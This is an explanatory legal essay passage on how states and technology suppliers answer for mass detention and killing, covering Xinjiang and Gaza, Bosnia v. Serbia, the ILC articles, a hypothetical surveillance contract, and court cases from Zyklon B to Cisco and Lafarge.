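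Whether Gaza is a mass killing depends on the definition. The Early Warning Project's definition excludes accidental killings of civilians in war. It also covers only killings within one country, so it fits Gaza poorly. Valentino's threshold is 50,000 intentional deaths of noncombatants within five years. If Israel killed 20,000 fighters, about 52,000 of the 72,000 recorded dead were noncombatants, which meets the threshold only if nearly all of them were killed intentionally. Excluding bystanders killed in attacks on real military targets would bring the count below 50,000. Adding unrecorded deaths from deliberate deprivation of food and medicine could raise it above 50,000 again.

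The table gives the classification that the evidence best supports in each case.

| Category | Xinjiang | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Democide | Yes, for deaths from torture and from camp conditions that officials knowingly tolerated. The number is unknown, and the survivors fall outside the definition. | Yes, for civilians whom soldiers targeted or deliberately starved, and very probably for many bystanders. For men wrongly marked by Lavender, it depends on how carefully officers checked the list. |
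| Mass killing | Not shown. China publishes no deaths in custody, and a raw count would include people who would have died anyway. | Probably, by Valentino's definition, if most civilian deaths were intentional or came from deliberate deprivation. The Early Warning Project's definition fits poorly because it covers killings within one country. |
| Genocide | Disputed. The Uyghur Tribunal found it on the basis of prevented births, but the UN human rights office did not. An intent to control the group is a reasonable alternative to an intent to destroy it. | Found by the UN Commission of Inquiry on reasonable grounds and rejected by Israel. The International Court of Justice has not ruled. |
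| Persecution | Yes, very probably. Officials imprisoned people because of their identity on a huge scale. China calls this counter-terrorism, and no international court has jurisdiction. | Probable. Judges of the International Criminal Court found reasonable grounds in 2024, based on the denial of food, water and medicine. Israel rejects the charge and the Court's jurisdiction. |

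## Rules of responsibility for states and for suppliers

Governments ran the campaigns in Xinjiang and Gaza, but companies supplied some of the technology. International law has separate rules for states and suppliers. A state answers to other states for conduct that counts as its own, and it must repair the damage. A supplier is a company that designs, sells, hosts or maintains technology that a state uses. Its staff can go to prison as accomplices, but the company usually answers only to national courts.

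### When conduct belongs to the state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its rules of state responsibility in 2001 after more than 40 years of work. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the 59 articles. They are not a treaty, but courts accept several of them as customary law. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state.

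Article 2 does not mention intent. Some obligations require intent, as the ban on genocide does, but the ban on arbitrary detention does not. Suppose the example state's system flags a schoolteacher in error and the police lock her up without a hearing. The state is responsible for her detention even if prosecutors cannot convict anyone. Wilmshurst and colleagues see limited scope for prosecuting people who do not know that their weapon mistakes civilians for military targets, and the same difficulty arises with arrests.

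Under article 4, a state's organs include its ministers, judges, soldiers and police, and the officials of its provinces and towns. The example state is therefore responsible for every arrest its police made and for the deaths in its camps. Article 7 also makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders, provided they act in their official capacity. If a guard broke camp rules by shooting a detainee for answering back, and the state then jailed the guard, Rummel would probably not count the death as democide. Under article 7 the killing is still the state's act, and the guard's trial is one of the ways the state makes amends.

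Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have public powers under the law, such as a security firm that a statute authorises to guard and discipline prisoners. Their conduct counts as the state's only when they are using those powers. A railway with its own police force acts for the state when its officers arrest a passenger, but not when its clerks sell tickets.

Under article 8, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If police told villagers to round up 50 members of the minority, the state would be responsible for the round-up. If the villagers had acted on their own, article 11 would make the state responsible only if it later acknowledged the round-up and adopted it as its own. Approval alone is not enough, so the law is narrower than Rummel's clause on private killers, which counts killings that a government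 merely accepts.

Under article 15, when a series of acts together amounts to a breach, the breach extends back to the first act, even if no single act was serious enough to be a breach on its own. If judges treated the persecution of the minority this way, it would have begun when the system read the first message, and the state would also owe reparation for the period before any arrest.

### Effective control in Bosnia v. Serbia

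Bosnia's case against Serbia depended on how much control article 8 requires. In July 1995 the army of the Republika Srpska, a self-declared Serb republic inside Bosnia, took the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. The government in Belgrade had given this army money and military support and paid some of its officers. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that the massacre was genocide, then considered whether Serbia had committed it, been complicit in it or failed to prevent it.

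The Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of Serbia, and it did not depend on Belgrade so completely as to be its instrument. The Court therefore had to apply article 8, which it read strictly as requiring that a state either gave instructions for the particular operation in which the crimes took place or had effective control over it.

The Yugoslav tribunal had used a looser standard in the *Tadić* appeal of 1999. It held Belgrade responsible for the Bosnian Serbs' acts because Belgrade had "overall control" of their forces, without requiring proof that it controlled each operation. The International Court of Justice found this unpersuasive because the tribunal tried only individuals and had not needed to decide when states are responsible, and because the standard would make states responsible for conduct that was not their own. Since nobody had shown that Belgrade ordered or controlled the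 killings, the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide.

The strict rule gives governments a reason to leave the worst abuses to groups they finance but do not command. Surveillance software could make this easier or harder, depending on how governments use it. If the example state sent a militia a list of 500 names and told it to detain the people on it, that would be an instruction, and the file would be evidence of it. If the state only gave the militia a password to search the database, the militia would choose its own victims, and the state would be helping without having effective control.

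### Complicity and the duty to prevent

Serbia's help to the Bosnian Serbs was substantial, and the International Court of Justice had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica used resources that came from Serbia's general policy of support. But complicity in genocide also requires the helper to know that genocide is under way or about to happen, including that the killers intend to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb commanders decided on the killings shortly before they began, and carried most of them out between 13 and 16 July 1995. Bosnia could not prove that Serbia knew of the decision while it was still helping. The Court left open whether an accomplice must also share the intent to destroy the group.

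A campaign of detention that lasts a year gives outside helpers far more time to learn what they are helping with than the few days at Srebrenica did.

Serbia lost on the duty to prevent genocide. This duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who may commit the crime, which in turn depends on its distance from them and its political and other links with them. No other country had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs as Serbia, and on 14 July a European Union negotiator personally pressed President Slobodan Milošević to get aid workers access to the people of Srebrenica. Serbia did nothing and said it was powerless.

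The Court held that Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide, whether or not it could have stopped the massacre, because it had means that might have helped and plainly did not use them. However, a state that ignores a risk of genocide breaches this duty only if genocide happens.

### Reparation without a conviction

The Court rejected Serbia's argument that no court could hold a state responsible for genocide before a criminal court had convicted an individual. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that a state's obligations under the Genocide Convention are not criminal in nature, and that the Court can decide for itself whether genocide took place, though it requires fully conclusive evidence. The example state would therefore be responsible for its camps even if every official who ran them had died or fled.

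The International Law Commission considered a category of "state crimes" for more than 20 years and then dropped it. A state responsible for a wrongful act must instead stop it and repair the injury through restitution, compensation or satisfaction, which can be an apology or a court's declaration. The example state would make restitution by freeing everyone still in the camps, restoring lost jobs and passports, and deleting the files. It would also compensate the survivors and the families of the 960 dead.

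The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia could not prove that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. Instead, the Court declared that Serbia had broken the Convention. It also ordered Serbia to hand over people accused of genocide, including the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, whom Serbia arrested four years later.

Another obstacle is that the International Court of Justice can judge only states that have consented to its jurisdiction. In the Bosnian case, it could apply only the Genocide Convention. It found massive killings across Bosnia and terrible conditions in the camps, but where intent to destroy the group was not proved, it could not decide whether these were crimes against humanity. The same limit would probably apply to the example state's camps until the planned treaty on crimes against humanity takes effect. Before then,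 another country could try to sue under the treaties against torture and racial discrimination, if both countries had joined them and accepted the Court's role. It would not need to have been harmed itself, because article 48 lets any state invoke obligations owed to the international community as a whole.

### Knowledge or purpose

None of these articles applies to a private company, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) cannot try one. France proposed jurisdiction over companies during the 1998 negotiations on the Rome Statute but could not get agreement. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor could still charge a supplier's chief executive or engineers.

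Aiding and abetting means helping someone else to commit a crime, with the state of mind the law requires, which differs between customary law and the Rome Statute. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe the usual test in international criminal law as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. The helper need not want the crime to happen. In 2013 appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal also required that the helper specifically direct the aid towards the crimes, but other judges there rejected this requirement in 2014.

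Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues call this purpose requirement rather high and note that many national systems do not have it. In Britain, for example, an accomplice must intend to help but can be liable even if indifferent to whether the crime takes place.

A sales manager who knows about the example state's camps and sells the police more software to earn a commission is an accomplice under customary law if the software has a substantial effect on the detentions. Under article 25(3)(c), she can argue that her purpose was to earn money. A prosecutor would have to show that she also aimed to help the police detain people, perhaps by citing a sales pitch that promised more arrests.

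Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute could make this difference less important. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and they need only know that the group intends to commit it. The contributor need not belong to the group, but ICC judges require the contribution to be significant. The officials who plan a campaign of mass detention are such a group, so the manager could be guilty if she knew their plan. General knowledge that the police abuse people would not be enough. The ICC has not yet tried a supplier on this basis, so a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

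The head of a company can also be responsible for crimes committed by employees under her effective control. For a civilian superior, the prosecution must prove that she knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information about them, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if the employees themselves committed a crime.

Companies face whatever liability national law provides. Most countries punish complicity, some allow the prosecution of companies, and victims can often sue for damages. The draft treaty on crimes against humanity would oblige its members to make companies liable where appropriate, subject to their own national law.

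### The Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011. They apply to every company, including where local law demands less of it, but they create no new legal obligations. What they expect of a company depends on how it is involved in a harm:

- A company that causes the harm should stop it and provide a remedy.
- A company that contributes to the harm should stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and provide a remedy for its share.
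- A company whose product or service links it directly to a harm that someone else causes should use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm. Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and a consultancy, point out that such a company has no duty to provide a remedy.

Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company without leverage should try to gain some, for instance by acting together with other suppliers. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship. Ruggie (2016), the political scientist who wrote the Principles, insisted that ending it must be an option when abuses are severe and there is no progress within a reasonable time.

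A company's category can change. In 2017 advice on banks, the UN human rights office said that a bank with only a direct link to a harm may come to contribute to it if the bank knows about the harm and takes no reasonable steps for a long time. The same reasoning applies to a technology company that keeps renewing a contract.

Companies should also investigate their effects on human rights, and keep doing so as conditions change. The United Nations warns that this will not automatically protect them from liability. It may even help prosecutors, since the company's files will record what its managers knew. But a company that doesn't investigate is no better able to explain to victims why it ignored the warnings.

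### Four contracts with the example state

Suppose the example state makes its 150,000 arrests over 150 days, or 1,000 a day. On day 120, a newspaper publishes photographs of the camps and the names of people who have died there. Until then, the company that supplied the flagging software had no reason to know about the camps unless the contract revealed them. The table shows how the result changes with the contract.

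| Contract | Accomplices under the knowledge test? | Accomplices under the purpose test? | Is the company's work attributable to the state? | Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard product | No, unless staff sell more after day 120 | Very unlikely | No | Directly linked |
| A classifier built to detect the minority | Yes, if staff knew that detentions would follow | Possibly, because the design is evidence of purpose | Probably not, but the police's use of it is | Contributes |
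| A hosted service with continuing support | Yes, from day 120 | Hard to prove | Usually not | Linked at first, contributes if it carries on |
| Company staff operate the system | Yes, and some may be perpetrators | Probably | Yes | Causes the loss of privacy and contributes to the detentions |

The company sells the ministry a standard text-analysis program that 400 shops and insurers already use to sort complaints. The ministry pays once, and its own engineers write the rules that flag the minority. The company's staff helped the state, perhaps substantially, but they did not know what it would do. What they learn on day 120 doesn't make them accomplices to arrests that the earlier sale had already assisted. If the ministry orders more licences on day 121 to speed up the flagging, the staff who deliver them know what the second sale is for.

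The ministry supplies 10,000 sample messages and asks for software that recognises the minority's language, its religious phrases and complaints about the government. The engineers can see from this specification that the state is selecting people by identity and opinion, though they might still believe that it wants a census or a study of public opinion. Now suppose that the contract pays a bonus if police detain at least half of the people the software flags. The state flagged 300,000 people and detained 150,000, so the company would earn the bonus. Its managers knew from the beginning that detentions would follow. They also cannot easily separate their wish for money from a wish for detentions, so this is the easiest sale to fit within the purpose test.

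A purchase order alone probably does not make a vendor the state's agent under Article 8, even though its engineers followed the state's specification. Whether Article 8 applies matters little, because the police who use the classifier are already organs of the state.

In a hosted service with continuing support, the company stores the minority's messages on its own servers, runs the software and updates it each month. By day 120 the police have arrested 120,000 people, with 30,000 arrests still to come. If the staff learn of the arrests from the newspaper and keep the service running, they knowingly help with the remaining 30,000, a fifth of the total, and help to cause the deaths that follow from them. If 600 detainees die after day 120 and everyone in the camps faces the same daily risk, about 115 of the dead will be people arrested after the company knew about the arrests. If the service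 also keeps the camps' daily roll call, the staff are helping to hold all 150,000 detainees.

A supplier can do most to stop the harm under a hosting contract, because it can switch the service off. Its managers' purpose may still be to earn the monthly fee, so an ICC prosecutor would do better to charge them with contributing to the officials' common plan. Wilmshurst and colleagues expect that in many cases the heads of digital service providers will lack the purpose that the Rome Statute requires. They make an exception for a provider that an authoritarian leader develops to carry out criminal policies.

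**Company staff operate the system.** Forty employees sit in police headquarters, read the flagged messages and decide which names go on the arrest list. To produce 150,000 names in 150 days, each must add 25 names a day. Because they know what the list is for and choose the names, a prosecutor could charge them as perpetrators of persecution. The chief executive could be responsible as their superior if she knew what they were doing and did not withdraw them.

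This is the only one of the four contracts under which the company's work clearly becomes the state's own conduct. If a statute authorises the firm to designate suspects, article 5 applies. If the employees work under police orders, article 8 applies, and the orders and database logs would show effective control. The government can't avoid responsibility by saying that a contractor chose the victims. The employees can't use the state's responsibility as a defence either, because article 58 leaves individual responsibility unaffected.

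### The arguments suppliers make

Suppliers often say that their products are **dual use**, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. This is a good defense for a company that sold a standard program once, without warning signs, but not for one that sold a classifier whose only function is to identify members of a minority. In cases between these two, the product's legitimate uses do not settle whether the supplier is responsible. For example, barbed wire is an ordinary farm product, but a merchant who delivers it to a camp, knowing that people are held there unlawfully, is helping to imprison them.

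The requirement of a substantial effect on the crime excludes most of those who trade with a bad government, though suppliers can fairly object that a knowledge test alone might make accomplices of them all. A cloud company that hosts the same government's tax records does not help the police to find anyone, and a baker who delivers bread to the camps is helping the detainees. The purpose test would protect these businesses too, but it would also protect the host that keeps the flagging system running after day 120. It excuses too much because it accepts profit as an innocent motive, and companies nearly always act for profit.

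A supplier also cannot excuse a sale by arguing that **someone else would have made it**, because criminal law does not require an accomplice's help to be indispensable. If five companies could supply the classifier and each used this excuse, none would be responsible, even though the state would have no classifier if all five refused. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the duty to prevent genocide. It held that a state cannot excuse its inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

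The argument is stronger when a court is deciding on compensation. Bosnia received none because it could not show that efforts by Serbia would have changed the outcome, and a victim who sues a supplier for damages may have the same difficulty. But the claim that a competitor was ready also needs evidence. Moving the messages of 2 million people to another host takes time, and at 1,000 arrests a day, a 30-day interruption from day 120 could have delayed or prevented all of the remaining 30,000.

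Suppliers can be accomplices even if, as they say, they have no control over how customers use the product. Control is relevant to attribution and to a superior's responsibility, but an accomplice is by definition someone who helps someone else to act. The seller of the standard program loses control when it delivers the software, whereas the host can end the service. A host may be unable to read files that its customer has encrypted, and so may not know what they contain. After day 120, however, its managers know who the customer is and what newspapers have reported about it, and they can ask. If they choose not to, a court may infer that they already knew the answer.

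### State-owned suppliers

Many surveillance companies belong to governments. Human Rights Watch reported that companies in the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group supplied the police platform in Xinjiang. Ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct. Baetens (2021) writes that a state in principle bears no responsibility for its companies, because they have separate legal personality, unless a court disregards that separation. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from the Berne Union, an association of export credit insurers, calls this a strong presumption that a claimant can rebut only by showing that the company is highly integrated into the structure of the state. It is not enough to show that the state holds a majority of the shares.

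Articles 5 and 8 apply to state-owned companies as they do to private ones. When a government uses its own company's software against its people, these rules rarely affect whether the state is responsible, since the police who act on the results are state organs anyway. The rules matter most when a state-owned company sells abroad. Suppose a company owned by a neighbouring country hosts the example state's system. If its managers made an ordinary commercial decision, the hosting is not the neighbour's conduct. If the neighbour's interior ministry ordered it as a favour to an ally, the hosting is the neighbour's conduct, and the neighbour is helping another state to persecute a minority.

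Under Article 16, a state is responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act, so the dispute over knowledge and purpose exists for states too.

The Guiding Principles give a state-owned company the same responsibility as a private one. They also expect the state to take additional steps, because it can appoint and question the company's managers.

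### The supplier's home state

If a private company hosts the system from abroad, the company's home state is not responsible for its conduct. Under the Guiding Principles, states must protect people within their territory or jurisdiction from abuse by companies, but human rights law does not generally require or forbid them to regulate what their companies do abroad. Some UN treaty bodies recommend such regulation. The European Union applies it to surveillance exports through its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which lets governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression.

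If the home state licenses exports, an official who approves one after day 120, knowing what the newspaper reported, is an organ of that state, and his approval could be assistance under article 16. Export credits and state insurance raise the same problem. The Guiding Principles call on governments to deny such support to companies that are involved in gross abuses and refuse to cooperate in addressing them.

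A home state has a firmer duty if there is a serious risk of genocide. The International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide has no territorial limit on its face and depends on a state's influence. A government that can order a company to switch off the servers used in a persecution has more influence than most of the persecutor's neighbours. If the example state began using the hosted files to list women for sterilisation, with the aim of destroying the minority, a home state that knew or should have known of that risk would have to use its legal powers to intervene. The Court did not decide whether there is any general duty to prevent persecution that carries no risk of genocide.

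### State and supplier compared

A state's responsibility is independent of its supplier's. Convicting a supplier's engineer does not reduce what the state owes the victims, and the engineer is still responsible if the state pays reparations. If the supplier sold the standard product once, before anyone knew of the camps, only the state is responsible.

| | The state | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
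| Who answers | The state as a whole, even after a change of government | Employees and directors individually. The company answers only under national law |
| Basis of responsibility | Its own breach of an international obligation | Help with a crime that others commit, or taking part in it |
| Link to the harm | Attribution: its organs, bodies with public powers, or people it instructs or effectively controls | A substantial effect on the crime, or a significant contribution to a group's plan |
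| State of mind | No general requirement. Genocide requires intent, and complicity in it requires knowledge | Knowledge in customary law, purpose in article 25(3)(c), knowledge of the group's intention in article 25(3)(d) |
| Failure to act | A breach if it ignores a serious risk of genocide and genocide follows | Rarely a crime, except for superiors. The Guiding Principles expect the company to use its leverage |
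| Earlier conviction | Not necessary | Not necessary, though someone must have committed or attempted the crime |
| Where | The International Court of Justice, if the state has consented, and some regional courts | The ICC for individuals, national courts for individuals and companies |
| Proof | Fully conclusive evidence for genocide | Beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, less in a civil suit |
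| Consequence | Ending the conduct, restitution, compensation or a declaration | Prison for individuals, fines or damages for companies |
| In the example | All 150,000 detentions and all 960 deaths | Depends on the contract. For the hosted service, the 30,000 detentions after day 120 and the deaths that followed from them |

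## Court cases against suppliers

In the example state, a supplier's guilt depends mostly on what its staff knew by day 120. Courts have rarely ruled on what real suppliers knew. In 1946, a British court convicted a seller of poison gas because he knew what his customer did with it, but many later cases were decided on whether the victims could sue at all.

### Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a form of prussic acid used to kill lice and other vermin. In a sworn statement now held by The National Archives in London, he said that his firm had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe. The SS bought it for its concentration camps, including Auschwitz, where the SS murdered about 1.1 million people, most of them in gas chambers.

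A British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, gives the charge as supplying the gas "well knowing" that it would kill interned Allied nationals. The prosecutor said deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. According to the report, the leaders had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic. He had proposed gassing people in closed rooms, as his firm gassed vermin, and had offered to train SS men. A stenographer remembered a report stating that Zyklon B could kill human beings. Another stenographer said that Tesch had told her about the gassings and had seemed as shocked as she was.

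Tesch denied all of this. His lawyer argued that the deliveries were normal for camps of that size, that the SS could have bought gas elsewhere, and that selling a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime.

The court gave no written reasons, but its legal adviser had told the members they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known its purpose. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and the British hanged them in May. It acquitted Drosihn, whose lawyer had argued that his client had no say over the deliveries.

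Prosecutors did not have to prove that Tesch wanted the prisoners to die. The evidence was less clear than the law, since the witnesses' accounts differed and Sehm had discussed his evidence with a friend who also testified. Two years later, an American tribunal acquitted directors of the chemical group I.G. Farben on charges involving the same gas. Judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023) noted that prosecutors had not proved that the directors knew what the SS was doing with it.

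### Computers and vehicles for apartheid

In 2002 black South Africans began suing Western companies in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring civil claims in federal courts over breaches of international law. The plaintiffs said IBM had supplied computers, software and training that the apartheid government used to produce identity documents and strip black people of their citizenship. They sued Daimler, Ford and General Motors over vehicles that the police and army used.

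Judge Shira Scheindlin let much of the case proceed in 2009. She distinguished ordinary cars from vehicles adapted for military use, and allowed the claim against IBM because the plaintiffs alleged that it had designed software specifically for the identity documents. She required only that the companies had known about the abuses.

Later rulings undid her decision. The federal appeal court in New York adopted the stricter purpose test that same year, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not cover conduct abroad. In 2015 the appeal court rejected the remaining claims. Ford's South African subsidiary had made and sold the vehicles, and the court held that Ford's control over the subsidiary was not enough to sustain the claim against Ford. IBM had allegedly done some design work in the United States, but the court found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that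 it aimed to help the government commit crimes. General Motors had settled in 2012 for up to $1.5 million, and none of the companies went to trial.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, a group of Falun Gong practitioners and relatives sued Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. China had banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement with tens of millions of followers, in 1999. The case concerned the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project to monitor internet use and link databases across the country. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had built parts of it to find Falun Gong practitioners, and that police had then detained and tortured them.

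The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, summarised the plaintiffs' allegations against Cisco, which no court has tested at trial. The plaintiffs allege that China lacked the technology for the system in 2001, when its police chose Cisco to submit a design. They allege that Cisco engineers in San Jose compiled and regularly updated a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong members, and that the system supplied police databases with practitioners' addresses, contacts, families and past interrogations. They also allege that Cisco later marketed an email tool as recognising pictures practitioners forwarded to one another, and trained agents of Office 610, the Communist Party body in charge of the persecution.

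The plaintiffs had three kinds of evidence that Cisco knew what the police were doing. Cisco presentations listed *douzheng* as one aim of the project. This is the Chinese Communist Party's term for its campaigns against enemies, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle". Shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights in seven years between 2002 and 2010. The US State Department had reported the torture of Falun Gong practitioners every year since 1999.

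In 2008 a Cisco sales presentation that mentioned Falun Gong leaked, and the company denied that it had helped China censor dissidents (Mark, 2008, *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity*). Cisco blamed the presentation on a low-level employee, according to the Taipei Times (2011). It also said that it did not customise products "in any way that would facilitate censorship or repression". Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, said that China got the same equipment as everyone else, with filtering functions that American public libraries use to protect children (Silicon UK, *Rights Group Says Cisco Aided Chinese Persecution*).

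Customisation was the most important factual dispute. If Chandler was right, Cisco was close to being a company that sold a standard product, although its salespeople may have known what the buyer wanted. If the signature library existed, Cisco had built something much more like a classifier for identifying a minority. The leaked presentation supports the claim that staff knew the police's aims, but it does not prove that engineers built anything customised. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported, from internal documents, that Cisco had seen the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity (American University Business Law Review, 2025).

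### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

A district judge dismissed the suit in 2014. According to Bloomberg (2023), he found it plausible that police had used custom-designed software to track believers, but was not convinced that the victims could sue in the United States over abuses in China.

The Ninth Circuit revived the claim against Cisco in July 2023, holding that the company's help, as the plaintiffs described it, had a substantial effect on the crimes. The judges compared Cisco's role to that of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whom an international court had convicted partly for giving rebels in Sierra Leone satellite phones and radio equipment. They also cited the case of Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an SS officer convicted at Nuremberg. He had located Communist officials and given lists of them to his unit, which killed them.

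Klingelhöfer's case is a better precedent for AI surveillance than the gas trial because he supplied names. But he belonged to the unit that did the killing, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that Cisco had not identified victims as directly as he had.

The Ninth Circuit judges rejected the defence that police could use the equipment lawfully, just as the Hamburg court had rejected a similar defence in Tesch's case. The absence of Chinese alternatives made Cisco's help more important. The judges also held that knowledge was enough for liability. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*, this deepened a split among American appeal courts, some of which require purpose. In a footnote, the judges added that the allegations would probably satisfy the purpose test too, because Cisco had tailored its help to the police's goals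 to win the contracts.

Judge Morgan Christen found the majority's analysis of complicity convincing but dissented from this part of the result. To hold Cisco liable, a court would have to find that the Chinese police and Communist Party had violated international law, which she thought could damage relations with China.

### The Supreme Court's decision

On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion concerns who may create a right to sue.

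The Alien Tort Statute gives courts the power to hear certain cases but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to create such rights in rare cases, but only if the rule of international law at issue was definite and widely accepted and creating the right was prudent.

Barrett concluded that the second condition can never be met, calling the class of cases in which judges could safely act "a null set". Suits over international law always involve foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because the court has to examine what a foreign government did. The power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress, and under decisions since 2004 a single sound reason to defer to Congress is enough to stop a court from creating one. Congress had also passed a narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Barrett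 left alone claims for piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors, the three offences that the Court associates with the original statute.

The claims against Cisco's executives failed for a different reason. The 1991 law allows suits against a person who "subjects" another to torture, and the majority read this to mean someone who causes the torture, not someone who assists it. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed, making the vote on this point eight to one.

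Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She argued that the Congress of 1789 expected judges to hear such claims without further legislation. In the 1790s, American officials thought the statute covered slave raids into Spanish Florida and French Haiti, which involved neither pirates nor ambassadors. She saw no reason why judges could recognise three offences that the statute doesn't name but not torture or genocide. Barrett answered that eighteenth-century judges believed they were finding such rights in existing law, while modern judges know they would be inventing them.

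Sotomayor also thought the danger to foreign policy was exaggerated. Congress and several presidents had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the suit, though it had objected to an earlier case against its officials. Foreign governments sometimes welcome such suits, as the Philippines did when victims sued the estate of its former dictator Ferdinand Marcos. By one count, plaintiffs had filed only 300 cases under the statute by 2022, and 52 had succeeded.

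She has the better argument on history, and the small number of cases weakens the claim that the old rule was unworkable. On foreign policy, the Ninth Circuit inferred in 2023 from the American government's silence that it had no objection, but by 2026 the government was supporting Cisco before the Supreme Court. That was a reason to dismiss this case, but it does not explain why no future case could be suitable.

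### What the decision left undecided

The Supreme Court denied the victims a right to sue without deciding whether Cisco was complicit. It made no finding on whether Cisco customised its products, what its managers knew, or whether knowledge is enough for complicity in international law. According to Sotomayor, Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises aiding and abetting. Cisco's lawyers at Davis Polk say in *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026) that the decision effectively ends the litigation, so the facts will probably remain untested.

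Foreign victims of technology exported from the United States have lost their best-known route to an American court. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 won't replace it, because it covers only torture and extrajudicial killing and doesn't allow suits against companies or accomplices. Congress could change this. In 2016 it gave Americans injured by designated terrorist organisations an express right to sue anyone who had knowingly given substantial help.

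The decision may also help companies that took part in abuses more directly. In 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI, an American military contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where CACI had supplied interrogators. A July 2026 brief published by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represents the three men, shows that CACI is relying on the Cisco decision in its appeal. Of the four contracts with the example state, the one in which company staff operate the system is closest to this case.

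### French cases over Libya, Egypt and Syria

French prosecutors can charge companies, so victims there do not need the kind of right to sue that the Supreme Court denied. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's Libyan government with Eagle, a system for intercepting internet traffic. Former prisoners said interrogators had confronted them with their own emails. Two human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and in 2021 investigating judges charged Amesys with complicity in torture. The company had said it sold the system to help Libya fight terrorism, at a time when France was rebuilding relations with Gaddafi.

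Nexa, which took over Amesys's surveillance business, sold a similar system to Egypt under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. Judges charged Nexa in 2021 with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. In 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charge against Amesys but cancelled the one against Nexa, which remained a suspect. A charge at this stage means that judges see serious evidence, but a court may still not convict.

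The leading recent example of a court convicting a company is the case of Lafarge, a French cement maker that did not sell technology. Lafarge paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups to keep its Syrian plant running in 2013 and 2014. JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that a Paris court convicted the company of financing terrorism and breaking sanctions on 13 April 2026. The court sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison. Kiefer and Lavite, whose organisations helped to bring the case, report in *An unprecedented verdict* (2026) that the court also convicted seven other people.

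The defendants said the groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant, and that it had gained safe passage for its trucks and protection from Turkish competitors. They found the defendants had acted for profit, which did not excuse them. Lawyers for Lafont and his former deputy announced appeals.

The company's French fines came to about €5.7 million, roughly what it had paid the armed groups, though it shares most of the fines with four former executives. Lafarge also pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to pay $778 million, according to a news report in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *French cement maker convicted of financing terror groups*.

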